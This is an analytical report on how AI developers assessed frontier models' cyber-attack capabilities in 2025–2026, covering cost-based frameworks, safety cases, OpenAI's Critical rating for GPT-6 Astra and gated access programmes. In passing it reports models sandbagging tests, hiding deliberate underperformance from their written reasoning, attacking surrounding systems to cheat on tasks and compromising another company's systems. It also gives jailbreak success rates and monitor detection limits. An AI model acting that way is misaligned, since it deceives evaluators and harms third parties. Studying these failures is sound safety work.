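An earlier proposal from Google DeepMind starts with the attacker's expenses. In their March 2025 framework, Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation, where statisticians track the price of a representative basket of goods. Here the basket contains attacks, and what matters is how much cheaper AI makes them. The method has four stages:

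1. **Choose the attacks.** The team analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. It selected seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks, for being common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.
2. **Find the bottlenecks.** Ten Google security experts studied 13 severe attacks from 2010 onwards. They estimated the time and money each phase would cost a typical Google security expert working without AI. Any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's total cost counted as a bottleneck.
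3. **Test the model on the bottlenecks.** The team used 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular.
4. **Combine the results.** A "cost differential score" should show how far the model could change the economics of attacks.

Across the survey's 13 cases, the weaponisation phase, or preparing the means of attack, was a bottleneck in nine and took about 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took about 19%, while installation took 3%. If a model made weaponisation 90% cheaper, the average attack would cost about 32% less (0.36 × 0.9). The same improvement in installation would save about 3%, so a developer who gave equal weight to progress in both would misjudge the danger.

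Rodriguez and colleagues tried the framework on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges (22%), but its success rate was 40% on those that involved staying hidden and about 6% on those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that the model lacked the skills to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They reached this verdict by judgement rather than calculating it from a total cost score.

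The costs also depend on who does the work. A phase that takes a Google expert an afternoon might stop a novice completely, but the 10% rule would not mark it as a bottleneck. The method is therefore better at showing where AI saves skilled attackers money than when it lets new people attack.

### Arguing that a model is incapable

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, adapt the idea to cyberattacks. Their template sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to create unacceptable risk, even without safeguards. The argument runs from a broad claim to specific evidence:

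- **Objective:** deploying the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
- **Risk models:** each describes an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the developer claims that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a security apprentice in finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
- **Proxy tasks:** these are CTF challenges that stand in for the real activity. Their cut-off scores should come from measuring how people at each level perform.
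- **Results:** the model scores below the cut-offs, and the developer shows that it ran the tests properly.

Developers should start with the risk models that require the least skill. If an AI model can't help with the easiest harmful attack, it is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The template also lists "defeaters", or reasons a step in the argument might fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks the model does badly. Another is that skills may interact, so that adding up scores on separate tasks misrepresents what the model can do in practice. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside validation of the tasks and cut-offs as supporting evidence, but they do not claim that it removes the problem.

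Writing the argument out lets a critic identify the step they reject. For example, someone might accept the scores but deny that CTF challenges are good evidence of an agent's ability to attack power stations. The template's main simplification is to treat every claim as either true or false. If an argument needed ten independent claims and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities in future versions.

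An argument from inability also assumes that the model tried. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). OpenAI has since reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on question-and-answer tests in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned explicitly about avoiding deployment restrictions. Although these were not cyber tests, the results make any low score weaker evidence of inability than it was in 2024.

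### What developers use now

Parts of both proposals have entered current practice. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended bottleneck assessments, which check whether a model performs certain tasks much better than other available resources do. The tasks range from planning an attack to carrying one out against a hardened target. The Forum advises developers to use several evaluations, but says it is still unclear which combination of evidence shows that a model has reached a threshold.

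In its April 2026 framework, Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds as early warnings for its full capability thresholds. They resemble OpenAI's canaries but have different consequences. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the full threshold and draws up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. But if it decides that the model is still far from the full threshold and the risk is acceptable, it may adjust the alert threshold instead. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the full one.

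Google DeepMind also requires safety cases, but only for models that have reached a full threshold. By then the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable, so it has to show that safeguards reduce the risk enough. That argument depends much less on capability scores than the one in the 2024 template.

OpenAI has kept its three tests, using them again for GPT-5.4 in March and adding another cyber evaluation for GPT-5.5 in April. In July it rated the GPT-5.6 models High but not Critical. It said the stronger models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets.

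### False alarms and misses

A combining rule can raise a false alarm about a model that lacks the dangerous ability, or miss a model that has it. False alarms do harm, partly because they can restrict tools that defenders need. But a miss could put a dangerous model on sale without adequate safeguards, so there is a good case for accepting some false alarms to avoid misses, as OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard does.

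GPT-5.3-Codex may have been rated High without meeting the threshold. Irregular calls the rating "a conservative deployment posture", and the model did not outscore the older GPT-5.2 Thinking in any category of Irregular's component tests, although the two models used different harnesses. It also failed every multi-stage scenario, which suggests that it could not automate a whole attack. But a model can also qualify as High by finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities, and Irregular's results don't rule that out. Nobody can say with confidence whether the rating was wrong, because no published test settles whether a model is High.

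Requiring all three skills makes sense if the model has to do everything itself, but people can sometimes supply a skill it lacks. Suppose a model builds excellent exploits but fails half the time. An experienced group could test the exploits privately, discard the failures and run the campaign itself. OpenAI's rule would miss this model. The attack-chain method would probably flag it, because the model greatly reduces the resources needed for a demanding phase, but this could be a false alarm if the attackers remained stuck at the next phase. The safety-case template handles the problem best in principle because each risk model specifies who the attacker is, but it fails if the developer leaves out the relevant attacker.

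Passing all three tests is less convincing if they measure some of the same skills. CVE-Bench consists entirely of web applications, which are also one category of the CTF challenges and the starting point of several range scenarios. In December, OpenAI also credited the rise in both CTF and CVE-Bench scores to compaction, which lets a model continue coherently after it has filled its working memory.

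Overlap between the tests can change the error rates a lot. Suppose a model below the High level has a 20% chance of passing each test by luck. If the three tests are independent, it passes all of them less than 1% of the time (0.2³). If they overlap completely, so that it passes either all or none, the false-alarm rate is 20%. Overlap also makes misses less common. A model that really is High, with a 90% chance of passing each test, would fail at least one of three independent tests 27% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the tests overlapped completely. The real tests are somewhere in between. They don't overlap completely, since the range score rose sharply from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex while the CTF score stayed level.

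OpenAI publishes most of the scores but not the cut-offs. Readers can roughly infer the one for CVE-Bench, but only because two models fell on either side of it. They can't tell how close GPT-5.3-Codex came to failing on the range, or whether OpenAI adjusted that cut-off when it added harder scenarios. Keeping the same percentage would have made the test harder to pass and misses more likely, while lowering it would have required someone to decide by how much. Publishing the cut-offs before each assessment would answer these questions.

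OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership reviewed earlier models' scores "alongside other relevant evidence" before deciding that those models were not High. Human review can catch what a formula would miss, such as a pass caused by a faulty scenario or a three-attempt difference that could be luck, but it also lets reviewers explain away an unwelcome score. OpenAI used this discretion cautiously with GPT-5.3-Codex, accepting the burdens of a High rating even though it called the evidence inconclusive. But if the model had failed three more attempts on CVE-Bench, the published reasoning would have supported releasing it as below High, even with the same results on the range.

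## What showed that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's top threshold?

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day, citing expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, but published no scores. On 1 September it said it had gathered more evidence and now believed the model met the threshold. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the tests in more detail.

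In August, OpenAI applied the same "cannot rule out" standard to Astra that it had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex in February. In September it made the much stronger claim that Astra had the abilities in the definition.

OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High because it could find vulnerabilities and "pieces of exploits" but could not complete an autonomous attack on a hardened target. To justify a higher rating for Astra, OpenAI had to show that the new model could turn those pieces into complete exploits or carry out a whole attack.

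### A perfect score on old flaws

In its September announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 repaired flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each task and counted anything it achieved in any attempt, so the score means that Astra ran code of its own choosing at least once on every task. In May, the best model had done this on 18 of the 41 tasks, with three attempts at each. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

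This scoring rule does not require a model to be reliable. A model that succeeded on half its attempts would have about a 97% chance of solving any one task within five tries and about a 27% chance of solving all 41 tasks.

OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task described in the system card, Astra could not build a working exploit from the flaw it was supposed to use. It then recalled a different flaw, catalogued in 2024, and succeeded with it. Real attackers use old flaws too, so this is still evidence of skill, but it shows little about what Astra can do to software whose flaws nobody has published.

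### Twenty newer flaws and two unknown ones

OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, reports that Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%.

According to noze, the drop from 100% to 39% is a sign that the original test was exhausted. But the drop doesn't show how much of the perfect score came from memory. OpenAI describes the new result as a rate of code execution, while the original benchmark pools several attempts and gives partial credit. The newer flaws may also be harder. Comparing the two models on the same 20 flaws is safer, and there Astra scored more than three times as high as Sol.

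During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Nobody had published those flaws, so the model can't have remembered a published solution. They are more relevant to the Critical definition than the rest of the test, because one way to meet that definition involves zero-day exploits, and the benchmark supplies known flaws.

### Other automated tests

OpenAI ran several more automated tests. The table shows three of them, with the ExploitGym scores as noze gives them.

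| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit (869 challenges) | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software of the kinds OpenAI uses inside its own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

In the SRE-Bench figures, a program counts as solved if the model succeeded in any of four attempts. The benchmark uses privately developed programs to avoid contamination, but it may not be much use for testing later models because Astra's score is so high.

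All but one of the flaws in Sandbox Bench are zero-days, so the test is closer to the threshold than ExploitGym is. It is still a puzzle with a hidden flag, which reveals to the model that a solution exists. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software alone, because other barriers surround it.

### A browser and an operating system

The evidence that best fits the wording of the Critical definition came from long experiments on widely used, hardened products. Security researchers working with an agent usually suggest where to look, contribute ideas and stop it from pursuing dead ends. OpenAI prohibited this, allowing its experts only to supervise the model for safety and check its results.

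Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. It had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents.

After 29 hours, Astra had a complete browser exploit that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's experts then discovered that the copy of the browser they had supplied lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

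Within 12 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would already need access to an account on that machine to use it.

In April, GPT-5.5 had spent several days on similar work, with some human redirection, and had not produced a complete exploit.

Without the second attempt, the mistake with the browser would have led OpenAI to report a success against a weaker target than it intended. It still seems reasonable to say that Astra worked "without human intervention" despite the follow-up request, because the experts were correcting their own setup and gave the model no advice about how to attack.

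OpenAI's two accounts of the operating-system test differ slightly. The September announcement describes an exploit that combined several flaws, while the system card describes one that needed a single flaw. Outsiders can't resolve the difference because OpenAI has withheld the product names, configurations and methods. Withholding them is sensible while the products may still be unrepaired, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well protected the products were.

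OpenAI refers to "several" of these experiments but gives results for only two, and it doesn't say how many runs failed. Astra broke both products, but the definition requires that it can do the same to "many" systems, so failures elsewhere would matter to that claim.

### The tasks Astra could not solve

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, its set of challenges against real products. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular reports that the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the seven in the top category, Elite.

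The zero-days Astra found varied in seriousness. One was in a widely used database system and could let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another let a phone app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them. A third was in a common browser, but Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections, and the flaw alone would not be enough to take over a browser with its normal protections on.

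Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of the browser and the operating system. The two organisations may have tested different products or used different standards for "hardened". Astra also had web access in OpenAI's experiments, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. Neither has published enough detail to show which explanation is right.

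OpenAI describes all of its evaluations as lower bounds, so some of the remaining challenges may be within Astra's reach.

### Zero-days in September, a whole attack in December

The evidence divides unevenly between the two routes to Critical, the exploit route and the campaign route.

| Evidence | Route | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit | Known flaws and possible contamination |
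| The 20 newer flaws | Exploit | Known flaws, apart from the two zero-days |
| ExploitGym and SRE-Bench | Exploit | Each covers only part of the work |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit | Puzzle format, and the targets may not be hardened |
| Browser and operating system | Exploit | Only two reported targets, with details withheld |
| FrontierCyber | Exploit | No success against fully hardened targets |
| CyScenarioBench | Campaign | Scenarios based on past incidents |
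| Zero Energy (December) | Campaign | No active defenders, and a start inside the network |

OpenAI did not say in September by which route Astra had reached the threshold, but all the test results in its announcement concerned exploits. The system card added results from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, on which Astra succeeded in more than half of its attempts. That was strong evidence that it could sustain a long attack, but weaker evidence of novelty, because Irregular builds the scenarios from real incidents. The card has no results from OpenAI's own cyber range, which OpenAI had used to test whole attacks in February.

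In September, a reader could therefore reasonably have accepted that Astra met the threshold by the exploit route, but still doubted that it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack by itself.

AISI's Zero Energy result removed much of that doubt. AISI had planted no route through the network, so GPT-6 Astra had to devise its own, and it did so in every completed run. This fits the requirement for a novel strategy.

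It is still debatable whether an unmonitored network counts as hardened, and whether an attack that began with some internal access was fully end-to-end.

The definition requires only one of the two routes, so anyone who rejects the rating now has to reject both sets of evidence. They could argue that two products are not "many" and that an unmonitored network is not "hardened". Both readings are reasonable, but they concern where OpenAI should draw the line and give little reason to doubt that Astra can find and exploit serious unknown flaws.

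### When the old tests stop working

OpenAI reached this verdict very differently from its February one, which relied on three set tests. By September it had retired two of them, the CTF challenges and CVE-Bench, because models were scoring too high for the tests to be useful.

The browser experiment is also more direct evidence than the February tests, which were only proxies. The threshold's definition concerns building zero-day exploits for hardened systems, and Astra built one, so interpreting the result doesn't require a cut-off score.

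Experts still have to judge whether the product was hardened, whether the supervisors intervened and whether enough systems were compromised. Readers can't compare two experiments on unnamed products the way they could compare two models' scores on the same tests in February. Those scores showed that a difference of a few attempts separated one verdict from the other.

The September evidence also shows less about consistency, which OpenAI had treated as essential in February. The reported successes against the browser and the operating system don't show how often Astra would succeed if it started again. The definition of Critical doesn't mention consistency, so OpenAI was entitled to apply a different standard in September.

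OpenAI could publish more of its reasoning even when experts make the final decision. In the biology section of the same system card, it gives an "indicative threshold" for each current test, often based on how well human experts performed, but it gives none in the cyber section. Such thresholds would make little sense for a single experiment on a browser, but OpenAI could have set them for the 20 newer flaws or for Sandbox Bench.

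### Should a company grade its own model?

OpenAI defined Critical, chose the evidence, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. It also changed how it graded SEC-bench Pro, a public benchmark of 183 flaws in browser engines, because it had concluded that the public grader could not accurately determine whether a model had found the intended flaw. It used another agent to audit the results and reported the change to the benchmark's maintainer. The change may well have made the scores more accurate, but OpenAI chose it for a test of its own model.

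It is hard to believe that OpenAI was too lenient, the usual fear about self-assessment, since it gave Astra its highest risk rating and delayed parts of the model's development and release. It could conceivably have exaggerated the risk, because a Critical rating also advertises the model's power to customers who want security tools.

Results from outside OpenAI make it unlikely that the company seriously exaggerated the model's abilities. Irregular found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol and confirmed zero-days in real products, although it worked with OpenAI on the assessment. AISI, a government body, tested the model on a network it had built itself.

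Later work on Firefox provides some indirect support. OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduced a model trained for security research. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) describes the model as a version of Astra and reports that it found 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. Bot Mutiny cautions that every figure comes from OpenAI's own tests. Mozilla's classification is still a useful check, because Mozilla had to assess and repair the flaws. But the model had received extra training, so its results don't directly show what Astra could do.

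Part of the objection still holds because of the timing. In August, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra's capabilities. When it released the model in September, Irregular was the only outside organisation with results in the card's cyber capability section. AISI published its Zero Energy results, which concern the campaign route, three months later. No outside tester has published a repeat of the browser or operating-system experiment, but OpenAI has reported the flaws to the affected maintainers, who can check them.

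Outside testing will matter more when OpenAI decides that a future model falls below a threshold, because a model can deliberately underperform but can't fake a working exploit. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform and hide it, could usually keep the deception out of its written reasoning. OpenAI says that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

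In the Zero Energy results, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated below Critical in July, never solved the range. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision on the campaign route but doesn't test the exploit route.

### GPT-6.2 and the same threshold

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI has since given the Critical rating to two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and considers them its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks.

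OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also separates the evaluations that informed the Critical assessment from "additional informational assessments". In the first Astra card, OpenAI listed its cyber tests together, so readers had to work out which ones had mattered most.

Outside testing came earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI finished running on Zero Energy before OpenAI published the card. AISI did not run GPT-6.2 Sol on Zero Energy, so there is no matching evidence that Sol can carry out a novel attack on a whole network.

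## How have the results changed what is released, and to whom?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached Critical, the company's top cyber risk level. The rating describes what a model can do, and OpenAI can still release a Critical model if it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Developers made several decisions of this kind in 2026. The table compares five of them.

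| Model and date | Finding | Action | Did a written rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | OpenAI could not rule out High | General release with monitoring, and identity checks for some users | OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for High models, and OpenAI applied them as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The model could build exploits and join them into attack chains | Access for defensive partners only | Apparently not, since Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold |
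| GPT-6 Astra, August | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | Pause of internal work that did not meet stricter controls | The framework requires safeguards during development for Critical models, and OpenAI acted before confirming the rating |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical | General release, with advanced cyber abilities held back | The framework requires sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI judged which ones were sufficient |
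| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Critical | Release to selected, vetted customers | Same as for Astra |

Developers responded to these findings by changing who could use a model, what it would do for those users and how closely they monitored its use, but no developer abandoned a model because of them.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: checks after suspicious use

Much security work is dual-use, meaning the same request could come from an attacker or a defender. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sorted cyber requests into three groups. Low-risk requests include ordinary educational questions. High-risk dual-use requests include complex exploitation and large-scale scanning that stops short of doing damage. The third group is harmful actions, such as stealing data from someone else's system, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse them.

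A two-stage monitor checked conversations as they happened. A fast classifier picked out those about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model sorted their content into categories. OpenAI could then send some high-risk traffic to a weaker model, or review the account and restrict or ban it.

Anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default. Only people who often used the high-risk functions had to verify their identity, so the check usually came after their behaviour had attracted attention. They verified through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI launched alongside the model for people such as penetration testers and malware analysts.

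The release also exposed an ambiguity in OpenAI's framework, which the company acknowledged could be read as requiring safeguards whenever it used a High model internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model could also act independently for long periods, and promised to clarify the text. This narrower reading made the internal safeguards depend on an ability for which OpenAI said it had no robust tests.

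### Mythos Preview: a restriction without a threshold

Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview in April, withholding it from general release and sharing it with defensive partners through Project Glasswing. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) describes Glasswing as giving vetted users access to capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block.

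Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.3-Codex, and it had stronger evidence for doing so. Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a whole network, while GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. However, Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold, so the company was apparently free to release Mythos Preview more widely.

### Astra in August: what OpenAI paused, and why

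When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical, it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to OpenAI, these included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

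OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. It links the pause to the Critical finding and reports that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing development at that level.

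OpenAI's own accounts link the two-week pause less clearly to Astra's test results. In September, OpenAI wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, in which agents taking a cyber test compromised another company's systems. In its August statement, it gave both the incident and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence that a capability threshold can stop training. The pause of non-compliant Astra work is better evidence, because OpenAI announced it with the finding and as a response to it.

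OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a written framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Astra's system card says the framework required safeguards even for internal use because of the model's cyber abilities and its capacity to act autonomously.

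It is less certain how much work the rule required OpenAI to stop. If the framework demanded a pause in development, as Fortune reports, a strict reader could object that some Astra training and testing continued. OpenAI stopped only the work that lacked adequate protection. A practical argument for continuing the rest is that some of it was needed to make the model safer. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority when it moved projects to the more secure systems.

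OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Up to an hour could pass before anyone intervened. That is shorter than the five hours that the fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy range took, but an agent that needs only a few minutes could do damage before staff stopped it.

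### Astra in September: one model, several levels of access

By the time OpenAI released Astra, it had reorganised its trusted-access programme under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers:

- **Daybreak Blue** provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and testing repairs.
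- **Daybreak Red** provides models specially trained for cybersecurity, for authorised work such as vulnerability research and testing exploits.

Applicants must verify their identity, make legal declarations about their work, and accept monitoring and limits on what they use the models for. OpenAI also announced that, from 1 September, individual members would need hardware security keys, which are physical devices that make an account harder to steal.

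The public version of Astra had the strictest cyber safeguards. A small group of testers had the first access for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how often the model completed different kinds of request with and without that access:

| Type of request | Standard Astra | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
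| Simulating attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The large differences show how much a user's access level can change what they can do with a model in practice. Access limits also hinder legitimate researchers, who would find the public model almost useless for these two jobs without Daybreak access.

Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, many of them closer to what an attacker would want. The models in the Red tier are much more permissive. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in August, completed 95% of these requests, compared with 2% for the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access.

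OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### GPT-6 Cyber: fewer refusals for fewer people

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber. At first, only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it. According to Shao, OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers within weeks.

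Shao reports that researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software on many servers, and that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. The total of 948 was more than five times what researchers had achieved with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The exploits could give someone with ordinary access to a machine full control of it.

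OpenAI trains its Cyber models partly to refuse fewer dual-use requests, so it relies more on vetting users for GPT-6 Cyber than for Astra, whose public version refuses most requests for advanced work, no matter who asks. Vetting users does little to prevent the model itself from attacking something without permission. To address this risk, OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set.

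### Why a top rating does not block a release

In OpenAI's framework, a higher cyber rating requires stronger safeguards. These can include limits on who may use the model and checks on those users, but a higher rating doesn't necessarily prevent release.

OpenAI had to show that Astra's safeguards covered the risk that attackers might use the model to build exploits or attack hardened targets, and the risk that the model might take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

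OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks in a fixed test set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training.

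OpenAI also had four private firms look for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But the company's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them before release.

To test for the second danger, OpenAI set very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and gave the models a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while customers use it, but acknowledges that the monitor could miss something or react only after the model has done harm.

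The rating still affected which safeguards a model received. On 22 September, OpenAI released two smaller models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High. It gave them the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 models rather than Astra's stronger ones.

The weakness of this arrangement is that OpenAI has no level above Critical. It gave that rating both to GPT-6 Astra, which it released to the public, and to GPT-6 Cyber, which only vetted customers could use. A future model could be far more dangerous than Astra and have the same rating, so any difference in treatment would depend on OpenAI's judgement about safeguards.

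### The case for giving defenders access first

The argument for gated access assumes that powerful cyber abilities will eventually spread to attackers. OpenAI predicted in February that these abilities would spread rapidly. Defenders who get the models first can repair flaws before attackers are able to exploit them. They would lose that head start if the models were withheld from everyone or released to everyone.

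Defenders need some offensive abilities because a large organisation may have thousands of possible flaws to investigate, and a working exploit shows which ones matter. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber found new flaws in Firefox and showed that 30 known problems were more serious than previously reported. OpenAI said Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports.

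Some evidence also comes from outside the companies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for new bugs in open-source and commercial software. OpenAI reports that the model was still making useful discoveries after tens of hours of analysis.

Ordinary safeguards make defensive security work difficult. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Trusted access lets a developer relax those refusals only for people it has vetted. Google now does something similar through its Fairwind Program, which, according to Shao, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

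Organisations with no security researchers can also benefit. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 in products and services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says approved partners can now do this with models from either Daybreak tier. A hospital might benefit through its security supplier without qualifying for access itself.

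The argument is strongest when somebody can repair the flaws quickly, as with Firefox, which has a large organisation behind it and updates itself on most users' computers. The 588 unknown Linux flaws are a harder case, because kernel maintainers have to fix them and administrators then have to install the fixes on a vast number of machines.

### The case against

The simplest objection is that safeguards fail. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI focused particularly on universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past its reasoning monitor and found six complete universal jailbreaks, or one every 229 hours. AISI developed one in only about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, AISI's jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited requests that OpenAI supplied.

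OpenAI did not consider these findings serious enough to delay the release. It argued that jailbreaks were hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. The claim that they were hard to find looks weak given AISI's result. Skilled attackers are the most likely to do severe harm, and OpenAI noticed that the more skilled testing groups found jailbreaks faster.

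On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught about 89% of the model responses it should have flagged, but roughly three-quarters of the responses it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that so many false alarms can delay the detection of real attackers.

Astra's results were much better, but a high refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying, so OpenAI's other safeguards still matter. If each jailbreak independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one of ten would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In practice the attempts would not be independent, the other safeguards would stop some of them, and repeated attempts might draw attention to the account.

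OpenAI does not expect its vetting to keep out every malicious applicant, and someone could also steal an approved user's account. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview more tightly, but at least a few unauthorised parties reportedly still got access, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai daybreak security ai*.

Another objection, made by O'Shei (2026) in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, is that vetted access gives a head start on defense to companies that can afford expensive contracts, but not to the open-source projects they depend on. A small group of volunteers may maintain code that thousands of companies use. They may be flooded with reports of flaws found by other people's AI, without the model or the staff to deal with them.

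OpenAI has tried to reduce this inequality. Individuals can apply to Daybreak, and in February the company said it was making its security agent Aardvark free for selected open-source projects. But it offered GPT-6 Cyber first to a small group of approved customers, so O'Shei's objection applies most to the strongest model. Supplying fixes along with reports of flaws would help maintainers more than access alone, although they would still have to check the fixes.

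Developers judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership made that judgment for Astra with the help of an internal report, and the company published only a summary of it. OpenAI says the full report contains information that could help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish it, but trusted outsiders could still review it in confidence.

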